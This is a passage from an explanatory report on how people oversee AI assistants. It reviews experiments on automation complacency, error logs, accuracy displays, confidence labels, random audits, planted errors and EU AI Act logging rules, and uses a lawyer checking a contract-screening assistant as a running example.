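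The results may differ because only one experiment reduced misses. Dixon and colleagues added false alarms without removing misses, since the perfect alarm had none. Wickens and Colcombe added false alarms and removed misses together, as designers usually do when they make an alarm more sensitive. Fewer misses gave pilots a good reason to rely on the alarm's silence, which could have outweighed their irritation. The alarms in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment were also right more often, about 72% of the time compared with 56% in Dixon and colleagues'.

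In all these experiments, people knew about the misses from instructions or feedback, but the lawyer who reads only flagged contracts doesn't. Knowing about misses should make her read more of the unflagged contracts, but she has to read those contracts to find the misses. False alarms might lead her to read more of them instead, if they make her doubt the assistant in general. She could then check an assistant with six visible false alarms more closely than one that made none and missed far more faults. But false alarms might also make her start dismissing correct flags, so they are a poor way to keep her alert.

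### Noticing a silent fall in reliability

An assistant can also get worse without warning, for instance after an update. A lawyer who has stopped checking its work closely may not notice, and even people looking for a decline can miss a small one.

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid, not a language model. Participants first learned how reliable the aid was, either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked each output and pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

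The table shows the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button by each point, calculated from Tan and colleagues' fitted statistical model.

| Starting reliability | Fall | After 20 screens | After 60 screens | After 100 screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 40% | 68% |
| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 73% | 91% |
| 90% | None | 1% | 4% | 9% |
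| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 28% | 55% |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 79% | 94% |

Most people eventually noticed a 10-point fall, but a 5-point fall from 90% went unreported almost half the time. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record sets high expectations, so people dismiss the first extra errors as bad luck. That fits the lower reporting rates in the 90% condition when the fall was small or absent.

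But people who started with the better aid were at least as good at telling a decline from no decline. They made far fewer false reports, and their reports rose more steeply with the size of the decline. A likely reason is that a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85% increases errors by half, while a drop from 75% to 70% increases them by only a fifth. The good record seems to have made people slower to report a decline without making them less able to detect it.

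The lawyer would do much worse than these participants, who checked everything and knew that a decline was possible. If she checks 30% of her research assistant's answers and catches half the errors in them, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors she catches per hundred answers from 1.5 to 2.25. She would need almost 700 answers to catch as many errors as occur in a hundred.

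### Too busy to check

People can leave an assistant's work unchecked without overestimating it, as the lawyer might before a Friday deadline.

Skitka's experiment is strong evidence that people can rely on an aid without checking it even when they don't overestimate its accuracy. The aid gave correct directives 94% of the time, and students estimated about 82%, yet they still followed most of its wrong prompts. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of the wrong prompts (a correlation of 0.66). Their estimates may also have mattered. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them, although the accompanying text describes the opposite pattern.

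How much people check an aid also depends on how much effort checking takes. In the first life-support experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checking steps when a fault was simple to verify and 91.1% when it was most complicated. The drop was clearest among students whose aid would also carry out the repair for them. They had seen the same run of correct diagnoses as everyone else, so they probably didn't skip the harder checks because they thought the aid was more reliable.

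Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency also arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The simulators all created that competition by giving people a target to track or a communication link to confirm.

Students who had seen an early failure checked more than others with exactly the same workload, so workload can't be the whole explanation. Seeing a failure plainly affects checking, but it is less clear that it does so by lowering people's estimate of reliability, since the extra checking continued after much of the lost trust had returned. Seeing one failure may teach people what a failure looks like, or make checking a habit.

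The right remedy depends on why the lawyer files contracts unread. If she overestimates her assistant, a record of its errors might change how she works, but if she is overloaded, she could accept that record and still not read the contracts. To find out which applies, her firm could ask her how many errors she expects in a pile of unflagged contracts, and then look at how many such contracts she reads.

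### When it is reasonable to check less

An overseer who checks a better assistant less is not necessarily complacent. Checking takes time, and a check is worth making only when

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × harm prevented > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes the lawyer 15 minutes and catches half of all errors, and an error that gets through takes her 10 hours to fix. With an assistant that is 80% accurate, each check saves an average of 60 minutes (0.2 × 0.5 × 600), so she should check everything. At 95% it saves 15 minutes, which is as long as the check takes. At 99% it saves 3 minutes, and she would do better to spend the time on something else. If an error took 100 hours to fix instead of 10, checking would be worthwhile until the assistant was 99.5% accurate.

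This rule is sensible, but it can go badly wrong with a biased estimate. If the 80% accurate assistant appears to be 97% accurate, the lawyer will calculate that a check saves 9 minutes and stop checking, when each check would really save an hour. The rule also leaves out that checking tells her how reliable the assistant is, so someone who stops checking altogether won't find out when the calculation has changed.

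People can also check too much, or trust their own judgment too far. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, students would have done better by obeying every signal than by combining the signals with what they saw. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial, found that access to a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, while the model alone scored higher than the physicians with or without it. Some of them would presumably have scored better by deferring to it more. Deferring more would have hurt the physicians in Pakistan, who received advice with planted errors. Whether deference is wise depends on the assistant's error rate on the task, which overseers find hard to judge.

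### Approving an AI agent's actions

Checking an AI agent, which carries out tasks such as editing files or sending email, often means approving an action before it happens. Many agents can ask permission for each step, and users can read the request, click "approve" without reading it, or tell the agent to stop asking. Software can log all of this, so approval records might show whether people check less as they gain experience.

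A rising rate of unread approvals would fit the loop, but also several other explanations. Users may have learned which actions are harmless and saved their attention for the rest. They may now inspect the finished work instead of each step, or watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong. They may be tired of approving each step. The agent may also have improved over the same months, which could justify less review.

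The average rate of unread approvals can rise even when no user's behavior changes. Suppose 100 people start using an agent. Half are cautious and approve 20% of actions unread, and the other half approve 80% unread, so the average is 50%. If 40 of the cautious users find the agent too much trouble and stop using it, the average among those who remain is 70%. A chart of unread approvals against experience would show a steep rise. Following the same people over time would avoid this problem.

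Researchers couldn't tell from an approval log alone what users believed. Summer Yue said she became overconfident after her agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but no approval log could have recorded that overconfidence. Another user with an identical log might have thought the agent quite likely to make a mistake and approved its actions because she was late for a meeting. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to ask users from time to time how many of the agent's next hundred actions they expect to be wrong, then compare the answers with both the approvals and the agent's actual errors. Even a log of careful-looking reviews could mislead researchers, since the life-support students opened every reading but couldn't say what was on the screen.

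## Records and displays that show every kind of outcome

The lawyer could keep a record of what the assistant did and how each case turned out, instead of relying on memory. Whether this improves her judgment depends on what she records, which figures she takes from it, and when she sees them.

### Single cases or a table

The most direct evidence that format matters comes from experiments without AI. Ward and Jenkins (1965) showed one group a series of single cases, another a summary of the totals, and a third the cases followed by the summary. *The effect of memory for serially presented causal information* (Barnes, 2005) reports that people who saw only the summary were the most likely to judge the relationship correctly. Those who saw the cases first did worse, although they received the same totals.

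Ward and Jenkins also tried to work out how people reached their judgments by comparing each person's answers with those that seven rules would give. Shaklee and Tucker object that the rules often gave very similar answers, with correlations as high as 0.80, so a good match with one rule doesn't exclude the others. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a summary helps than of how it helps.

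In *Assessment of an Information Integration Account of Contingency Judgment*, Kao and Wasserman (1993) ran two experiments in which the two things being judged were never related, so anyone who reported a relation was wrong. People were more accurate, and weighed the four cells more evenly, when they saw the cases in a table than when they saw them one by one. Many still used faulty strategies with the table. About 80% of those people seemed to give each cell its own weight and average the results, as did about 70% of those who used faulty strategies with single cases.

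Memory explains part of the difference. In Barnes's own experiments, people saw cases one at a time, recalled how many there had been of each kind, and judged the relationship. In two of the four experiments, their judgments followed the numbers they remembered more closely than the true numbers. But forgetting can't easily explain why people who saw the cases before the summary did worse than those who saw only the summary. The individual cases may have left an impression that the totals didn't fully replace. A lawyer who gets her first error report after six months with an AI assistant is in a similar position and would probably benefit more from seeing a record before she starts.

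Organising the evidence may not help much if people don't understand what to do with it. Shaklee and Tucker told half of their 80 pupils to sort the case cards into a two-by-two grid before judging. These pupils got 1.76 out of every 3 problems right, and the others got 1.75. Half of the others sorted the cards anyway, which may have hidden a benefit. A five-minute discussion of what it means for two things to be related raised the average from 1.6 to 1.9.

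Mata divides this kind of judgment into steps: deciding which evidence is relevant, sampling it, interpreting it, remembering it and combining it. A table removes the need to remember the evidence and makes combining it easier, but it can't correct a sample that leaves out the unflagged contracts or a wrong answer that the lawyer recorded as right.

### Which percentages help

Du and colleagues tested which figures people use best in an experiment with 60 students and a simulated conventional threat detector. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred, and also had to report anyone who appeared in drone photographs. The detector sounded an alarm when it found someone. Students could trust the detector or check the photographs themselves, but they couldn't see the circle while they checked.

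Each student worked with a weaker detector and a better one, and saw one kind of figure for both. Du and colleagues made sure every student could calculate that figure, and kept it on the screen throughout.

| Figures shown | Values for the weaker detector | Silences accepted without looking (weaker / better detector) | Combined score out of 15 (weaker / better detector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 74% of verdicts right | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
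| Predictive values | 54% of alarms right, 92% of silences right | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% of threats caught, 69% of harmless scenes passed | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

Students who saw hit and correct-rejection rates had the lowest scores. To work out how far to trust a silence, they would have had to combine those rates with how common threats were, which they could only estimate. Students who saw predictive values could read the answer off the screen and accepted the most silences, but their scores weren't reliably better than those of students who saw the overall figure.

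The extra points came from better steering. The three groups were about equally accurate at finding threats, and their trust ratings didn't differ reliably. A display can therefore change what people do without changing how much they say they trust a system.

Du and colleagues argue that if 92% of silences are correct, people should ideally accept about 92% of them. This is doubtful, because a student can't tell which 8% to check. If all silences look alike, she should check all of them or none, depending on whether checking is worth the effort. The scores are better evidence that the students who saw hit rates checked too much. All three groups also followed alarms less often than their accuracy warranted, partly because some students found the steering boring and preferred to look at the photographs.

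For the contract assistant, the equivalent of the last row is that it catches 60% of faults and leaves 96% of sound contracts alone. The lawyer also needs to know the chance that an unflagged contract is faulty, which is about 9%, since 16 of the 170 unflagged contracts were faulty. Like the share of flags that are right, this chance depends on how common faults are. It would rise to about 22% if 40% of the contracts were faulty instead of 20%. The record should therefore keep the four counts so that the lawyer can recalculate.

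Earlier studies that Du and colleagues review mostly agree with their results. Wang and others gave people an aid for identifying soldiers on a screen. It was always right when it identified a friend, but its "unknown" could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person. People relied on the aid more appropriately after learning how often "unknown" was a reason for concern. In a study by Bagheri and Jamieson, people learned only an aid's hit rate, and this had no apparent benefit. But predictive information doesn't always help. When Fletcher and others added rings to a sonar display to show how likely each return was to be a target, people became no better at telling targets from noise.

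People who see how every case turns out may hardly need such figures. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) had people steer while detecting threats and gave them feedback after each trial. They adjusted separately to how often the alarms were right and how often the silences were right, and those who also had likelihood information adjusted only slightly faster. The lawyer gets almost no feedback about unflagged contracts, so she probably has more to gain from a display, provided that someone has checked enough of those contracts to supply its figures.

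### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

An accuracy figure can come from a developer's tests or from the overseer's own cases, and the two figures may differ. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examines how people combine them. The study used the same speed-dating task as Lu and Yin, in which people could change each of their predictions after seeing the model's.

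In the first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions each. Some read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model. Halfway through, a screen showed each person their own score and the model's score, which was always 80%.

Before people saw that screen, they followed the model more when its stated accuracy was high. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched from their own answer to the model's before the screen, and only 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no clear difference.

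In the second experiment, with 757 people, the model's observed accuracy was either 55% or 100%. Whether the stated accuracy was 60% or 90% no longer mattered detectably after people had seen 55%, but it still mattered after they had seen 100%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, confirmed that observed accuracy affects reliance regardless of the stated accuracy. In that experiment, stated accuracy kept some influence even after people had seen 55%, perhaps because the two stated values, 50% and 90%, were further apart.

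Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it. Neither measure shows that people made better decisions. The model's predictions were identical whatever figure people had read, so those who followed the "95%" model more closely may also have accepted more of its mistakes. In Du and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the display improved people's scores while their trust stayed about the same.

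It's also debatable how much weight people should have given to 20 cases. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence against a stated accuracy of 90%. But the test cases may not resemble the overseer's own, and then her 20 are more relevant than the developer's thousands. She can't weigh this from two percentages alone. A display that read "Right on 450 of 500 test contracts and 16 of your last 20" would at least give her the sample sizes.

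People also seem to judge a model against themselves. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that people tended to trust the model more if it had scored higher than they had, unless its score was far below the stated accuracy. A display could therefore include the overseer's own results. The lawyer might think less harshly of an assistant that misses 40% of faults if she knew that she misses 30% when she is tired. (Few lawyers know any such figure about themselves.)

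Seeing the total number of errors a system has made can also improve people's opinion of it. Du and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and others in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 pictures with the help of an aid. Those who then learned how many errors the aid had made rated it more favourably than those who didn't, who may have remembered more errors than there were. Lu and Yin found that an overall accuracy figure can stop people from judging a model by how often it agrees with them.

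### Confidence labels

A confidence label on each answer could help people decide which answers to check, which an overall figure can't do. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested such labels with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study got about 26% right.

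On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence when the AI was right or low confidence when it was wrong, and the AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven others, the label showed the reverse, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The label showed medium confidence on the remaining five.

Fregosi and colleagues measured two opposite mistakes, each as a ratio of bad responses to good ones:

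| | Label matched the answer | Label was the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, compared with keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite the AI's right one, compared with switching | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The larger effect was on how often people refused good advice. When the AI gave a right answer with low confidence, people who had been wrong usually stayed wrong.

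But this experiment doesn't show that adding confidence labels improves decisions, because nobody worked without them. The same people saw both kinds of label, and across the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the labels pointed the right way on eight and the wrong way on seven, so they were nearly worthless as a guide. Participants apparently followed high-confidence answers and discounted low-confidence ones throughout, which worked on some puzzles and failed on others. The puzzles also differed between the two conditions and came in a fixed order.

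Confidence labels can sway an overseer even when they are uninformative. Participants rated the AI's help at 2.48 out of 4 when it was confident and 1.87 when it was unsure. Whether the label matched the answer's correctness made less difference, with ratings of 2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it was reversed. Many participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment never learned that an AI's confidence was reversed, even though they saw the truth after every answer. Before the lawyer uses an assistant's confidence to decide what to check, she should compare it with a record of how often its confident answers were right.

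### An outcome log

The experiments used records that were complete, and hers won't be. A usable log has to separate what the assistant did from what anyone later found out. Here are some entries for the contract assistant:

| Task and version | What the assistant did | How the lawyer checked | True outcome | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease, version 1 | Flagged the break clause | Read the whole contract | Faulty (hit) | Serious |
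| Supply contract, version 1 | Flagged the liability cap | Read the whole contract | Sound (false alarm) | 15 minutes lost |
| Lease, version 1 | Silent | Not checked | Unknown | Unknown |
| Licence, version 1 | Silent | Chosen at random, read in full | Sound (correct refusal) | None |
| Lease, version 2 | Silent | Not checked, client complained in June | Faulty (miss) | Serious |

Recording the task type and version lets her see whether errors are concentrated in leases or began after an update. If the assistant reports that it can't read a scanned page, she should enter "declined" rather than "silent", because it hasn't judged the contract to be sound. For a chat assistant, she would also record any confidence it expressed.

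The entry about checking should include how thorough the check was and why she made it. Contracts she picked at random can represent the ones she didn't read, unlike contracts that came to light through a complaint. "Unknown" needs its own category, because someone adding up the column can too easily count a blank cell as a success.

Suppose that of the 200 contracts, she reads all 30 flagged ones and a random 34 of the 170 unflagged ones, and that a full reading reveals any fault. She finds 24 hits, 6 false alarms, 3 misses and 31 correct refusals. The outcomes of the other 136 are unknown. The table compares three summaries of the log with the true figures, which she doesn't have.

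| | Unknowns counted as right | Unknowns left out | Random sample scaled up | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 86% | 89.5% | 89% |
| Share of silences that are right | 98% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Share of faults caught | 89% | 89% | 62% | 60% |

Counting unknowns as right makes every figure too high. Leaving them out corrects the figure for silences, but the assistant still appears to catch 89% of faults. She read every flagged contract and only a fifth of the others, so her log contains all of the hits but few of the misses. She therefore has to count each unflagged contract she read as five. The 3 misses become 15 and the 31 correct refusals become 155, so the assistant caught an estimated 24 out of 39 faults, or about 62%.

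If she hadn't chosen the 34 at random, she could give only a range. The assistant would have caught 89% of the faults if every unknown contract were sound, and 15% if every one were faulty. This range is too wide to be much use, but it accurately reflects what she could prove from such a log.

Her work display should be simpler than the log. When she opens an unflagged contract, a line such as "34 like this read in full: 3 faulty. 136 not read" would give her the figure she needs for that decision. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Neyedli and others in which people relied on an aid more appropriately when the display integrated the aid's likelihood information than when it showed that information separately. So the line should probably appear beside the contract rather than in a monthly report.

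The display should also show how severe each error is. The scaled-up log contains 21 errors: 6 false alarms and 15 misses. At the earlier figures of 15 minutes per reading and 10 hours per missed fault, the false alarms waste 1.5 hours in total and the misses waste 150 hours.

### Cost, small samples and updates

Reading 34 extra contracts at 15 minutes each would take the lawyer eight and a half hours. In this example the time is well spent, because the 3 faults she finds would have taken 30 hours to fix. Software can record the date, the version and what the assistant did, so she only has to enter the check and the outcome. If she had to type in everything, she would probably stop during the first busy week, and the record would lack the cases she had been too rushed to check.

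Even 34 contracts are a small sample. If she had found 2 misses instead of 3, she would have estimated that the assistant catches 71% of faults, and with 4 she would have estimated 55%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%. Dividing the sample by contract type increases the uncertainty. If she reads seven unflagged leases and all are sound, the true share of faulty ones could still be as high as a third. A display should therefore give the count instead of "100% reliable on leases", and perhaps show no percentage until she has read many more.

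Software updates make old entries out of date, so each version needs its own totals. This could leave the lawyer with an empty table every few months. An easy remedy is to run the new version on old contracts whose outcomes she already knows, but simply counting the faults each version catches will favour the old one. Her log has 27 known faults, and the old version caught 24 of them, mostly because its flags are how she found them. A new version that was just as good overall, but missed different faults, would catch about 16, and she might reject it as far worse. If she again counts each of the 3 faults the old version missed as five, the comparison becomes fair on average, though with so few misses it is still very rough.

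### When a display causes too much distrust

A display of errors can also make people trust a good assistant too little. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who saw an aid's errors came to distrust even reliable aids. In Du and colleagues' experiment, people who saw hit and correct-rejection rates looked at photographs they had little reason to check, and steered worse as a result. A lawyer who reads a list of 15 serious misses may stop using an assistant that also found 24 faults, some of which she would have overlooked.

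A list of failures alone is probably the worst format, because it shows neither how many cases there were nor what would have happened without the assistant. The lawyer's log includes all four outcomes, so it shows the number of cases. To learn how people do without the assistant, she would need colleagues to screen some contracts unaided and someone else to check for the faults they missed. If her colleagues miss half of all faults, an assistant that misses 40% is an improvement, though she may still want a person to read the most important contracts.

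Users can't tell from a record how much checking is enough. In Yin and colleagues' study, participants changed how far they followed the model when they saw its score, but someone could respond to the same score by checking more carefully or by giving up on the model. A firm that wants better contracts should therefore measure whether the display reduces missed faults, rather than judge it by whether trust rises or falls.

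### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires both logs and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A contract screener in a private law firm probably isn't high-risk. An assistant that chooses trainees, like the one in the earlier example, generally would be, because the Act's list includes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

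Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 12 doesn't require anyone to record whether an output was right. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the logs must include at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A log that kept to this minimum would include the input data for right and wrong matches, but not for searches that should have found someone and didn't. Similarly, a lawyer who reads only the contracts a system flags has no record of the ones it should have flagged but missed.

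Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much. In Skitka's flying task, a reminder to verify, shown with every prompt, made no difference.

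These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

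Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 specifically requires a firm to show its overseers a tally of the system's errors. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the accuracy that the provider found in testing, so overseers may well see that figure but never the accuracy observed in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but many outcomes take longer than that to appear. A firm that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the assistant's assessments when its trainees' first annual reviews came in.

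Also, the IT department could keep the logs while the partners who approve the trainees see only the 30 names the assistant picked. The full log would show the partners the 70 rejected applicants, but not that 49 of them would have done well.

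## Audits, planted errors and training that expose failures

A log holds only the outcomes that somebody has found out. To learn about the rest, somebody has to go looking for them.

### Auditing at random

In a random audit, someone draws cases at random from everything the assistant did and checks whether it handled each one correctly. The sample has to include work that nobody doubted. For the contract assistant, this means what it left unflagged as well as what it flagged, and for a chat assistant, it includes answers the lawyer has already used and questions the assistant declined.

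Software should pick the cases to audit, because a busy lawyer choosing "at random" may choose the short ones. It should pick them after she has accepted or rejected the work, since she would probably check a case more carefully if she knew it would be audited. The auditor also shouldn't know what the assistant concluded. Blair and Maron took a similar precaution with their lawyers.

Suppose the auditor reads 100 unflagged contracts and all of them are sound. The assistant may still miss faults, because a low failure rate would often produce the same result. If a share r of the unflagged contracts is faulty, the chance that n random ones are all sound is (1 − r)^n. That chance falls to 5% when

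(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20.

| Random cases, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Faults that could remain in 10,000 unflagged contracts | Reading time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
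| 30 | 10% | 1,000 | 7.5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 75 hours |

The firm would need about 3,000 readings with no failures, or 750 hours of work, to show that a failure happens less than once in a thousand cases. Few firms would pay for that, so random audits suit common failures much better than rare ones.

The bound also assumes that the auditor never misses a fault. If the auditor catches only half of them, the bound doubles, and the failure rate could be as high as 6% even when the auditor finds no faults in 100 contracts. If the auditor catches every fault and finds one among the 100, the upper bound is about 4.7%.

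The firm needn't audit the same share of every kind of case. It may want to look harder at flags, for instance, because they decide which contracts the lawyers rewrite. But then it has to weight the results, as the lawyer did with her log, counting each audited case as

number of cases of that kind / number audited

Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 contracts in a year and declines to judge 100 of them because it can't read the scan. The firm audits 160 contracts. A refusal is wrong if the scan was legible.

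| What the assistant did | Cases | Audited | Found wrong | Each counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the contract | 300 | 60 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Stayed silent | 1,600 | 80 | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Declined to judge | 100 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 2,000 | 160 | 27 | | 240 |

Without the weights, the assistant seems to be wrong 17% of the time (27 of 160), but the weighted figure is 12% (240 of 2,000). The raw figure is too high because the sample contains too many flags and refusals, which were wrong more often than silences. As with the log, though, the uneven sample exaggerates the share of faults caught, which is 87% in the raw audit (48 of 55) but about 63% after weighting (240 of 380).

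That 63% is still uncertain. Seven faults in 80 readings are consistent with a failure rate of about 4% to 17%, so the assistant might catch between 45% and 80% of faults. Most of the uncertainty comes from the cases where the assistant was silent, so any extra hours should go to checking more of them.

### Planting errors to test the checker

An audit counts only the errors the auditor catches. To estimate what share that is, the firm can plant known errors in the assistant's work and count how many the lawyer checking it finds. If she finds 24 of 40, her checks catch about 60%, and she can divide her count of real errors by 0.6 to estimate the total.

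Airports have for years tested security screeners with planted threats, a method called threat image projection. The system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. EU rules require more training for screeners whose scores fall below a set level. The system measures screeners' performance and does not involve an AI assistant.

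*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether these scores predict how well screeners detect real threats. It covers about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9% of images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Across 1,184 of these tests, an increase of one standard deviation in a screener's planted-image score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item. That would correspond to a rise from the average 79% chance of success to roughly 85%.

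So the scores can rank screeners, but they poorly predict how many real threats a screener will catch, because people caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% would detect 90% of real threats.

One reason may be that many planted images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. Screeners usually catch planted threats, so the researchers took a quarter of the images from those that screeners had missed, then corrected the ratings for this oversampling. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, and others were where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a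 small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with threats among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with threats inside a bag.

A screener who learns to spot such flaws can score well without getting any better at finding bombs. Familiarity with the images could have the same effect. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose to above 90% over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but the data can't show whether the screeners improved through training or experience or came to recognise the images.

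The higher scores also made the test less useful, because screeners' scores differed less. A first rough comparison between screeners took 93 plants per person in the first six months and 189 in the last six. Decisions with consequences for one person, such as compulsory retraining, need about 214 on average.

A law firm couldn't test each lawyer on 100 planted errors. If 2.9% of contracts contained one, a lawyer would have to read about 3,400 contracts to see 100. A lawyer who reads 500 contracts a year would see 14 or 15. The firm shouldn't rate anyone on so few cases, but it could pool all its lawyers' results to estimate how many errors their checks miss.

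The firm could also use the same planted errors to test the assistant. Suppose it takes 50 old contracts, each with one known fault, changes the names, and runs them through the assistant before a lawyer sees them. If the assistant flags 30 of the faults and the lawyer finds 8 of the other 20, both have missed 12. However, these faults may be easier to find than the ones that still escape notice, because someone has already noticed them.

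### Whether plants keep people alert

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which the share missed rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

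None of this work involved people checking AI output, and reading a contract is not much like searching a picture. But if the effect carries over, people will become worse at checking an assistant as it improves. Suppose an assistant gives 200 wrong answers per thousand and its overseer misses 10% of them, so 20 get through. A better assistant gives 10 wrong answers per thousand, but the overseer now misses 40% of them, so 4 get through. The client is still better off with the better assistant, but the overseer catches only 60% of its errors while probably believing that she catches 90%.

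Planted errors might help by making errors more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where 102 students searched for a letter T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials, and students got no feedback on these. In another block, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. For about half the students, the added trials were scattered among the ordinary ones and always contained a T. The other students did them all together in the middle of the block, and half of them contained a T. Both versions raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. Students also took longer to decide that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8.

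The benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both T and O, planting mostly one letter helped them mainly with that letter. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew attention to similar-looking items and did not make students inspect more of the picture. By analogy, a firm that plants only invented court cases may make its lawyers quicker to notice invented cases but no better at noticing a real case that doesn't support the argument. Omissions would be the hardest errors to cover, because nothing on the page draws attention to a missing clause.

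Other evidence is less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and others tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, such as forcing people to slow down or having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms. In the breast-screening study, adding test cases to the workload did not improve detection compared with having two people screen.

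Feedback can also make people less vigilant. If targets are rare and people learn the truth after every case, almost all of the feedback confirms that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets, but only when they received feedback. A lawyer who is told that each of 50 contracts was sound may learn mainly that checking is a waste of time. Buser and colleagues worry that airport screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted.

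Researchers have planted errors in AI output to see how people would respond, as in the trial with physicians in Pakistan and the study that put false statements into a language model's answers. They didn't test whether planting errors regularly makes people better at checking over months of work, so the idea that it would do so for AI assistants is still a guess based on research on visual search. A firm that planted errors would also need a dependable way to remove each one before the work reached a client.

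### Practising on failures

Training can show people failures before they start to depend on a system. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed trainees to failures of conventional automation, which made them less complacent but did not clearly remove automation bias. The "looking but not seeing" in the later life-support experiments suggests why complacency can fall while automation bias remains. Training that makes people open more readings won't help them take in what the readings show.

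Practice on an AI adviser's failures has had a disappointing result. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's verdict with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and could change their answer. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after, and the AI was right on eight of each ten.

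In the training, participants "debugged" the AI on eight more reviews. They said whether its verdict was right, corrected its highlighting, and then saw the answers. The AI was wrong on four of the eight, and the highlighting was unhelpful on four. He and colleagues hoped people would learn when to trust the AI. A control group did eight ordinary reviews without feedback.

| | Before the debugging | After it |
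|---|---|---|
| Participants' final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's verdict after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |

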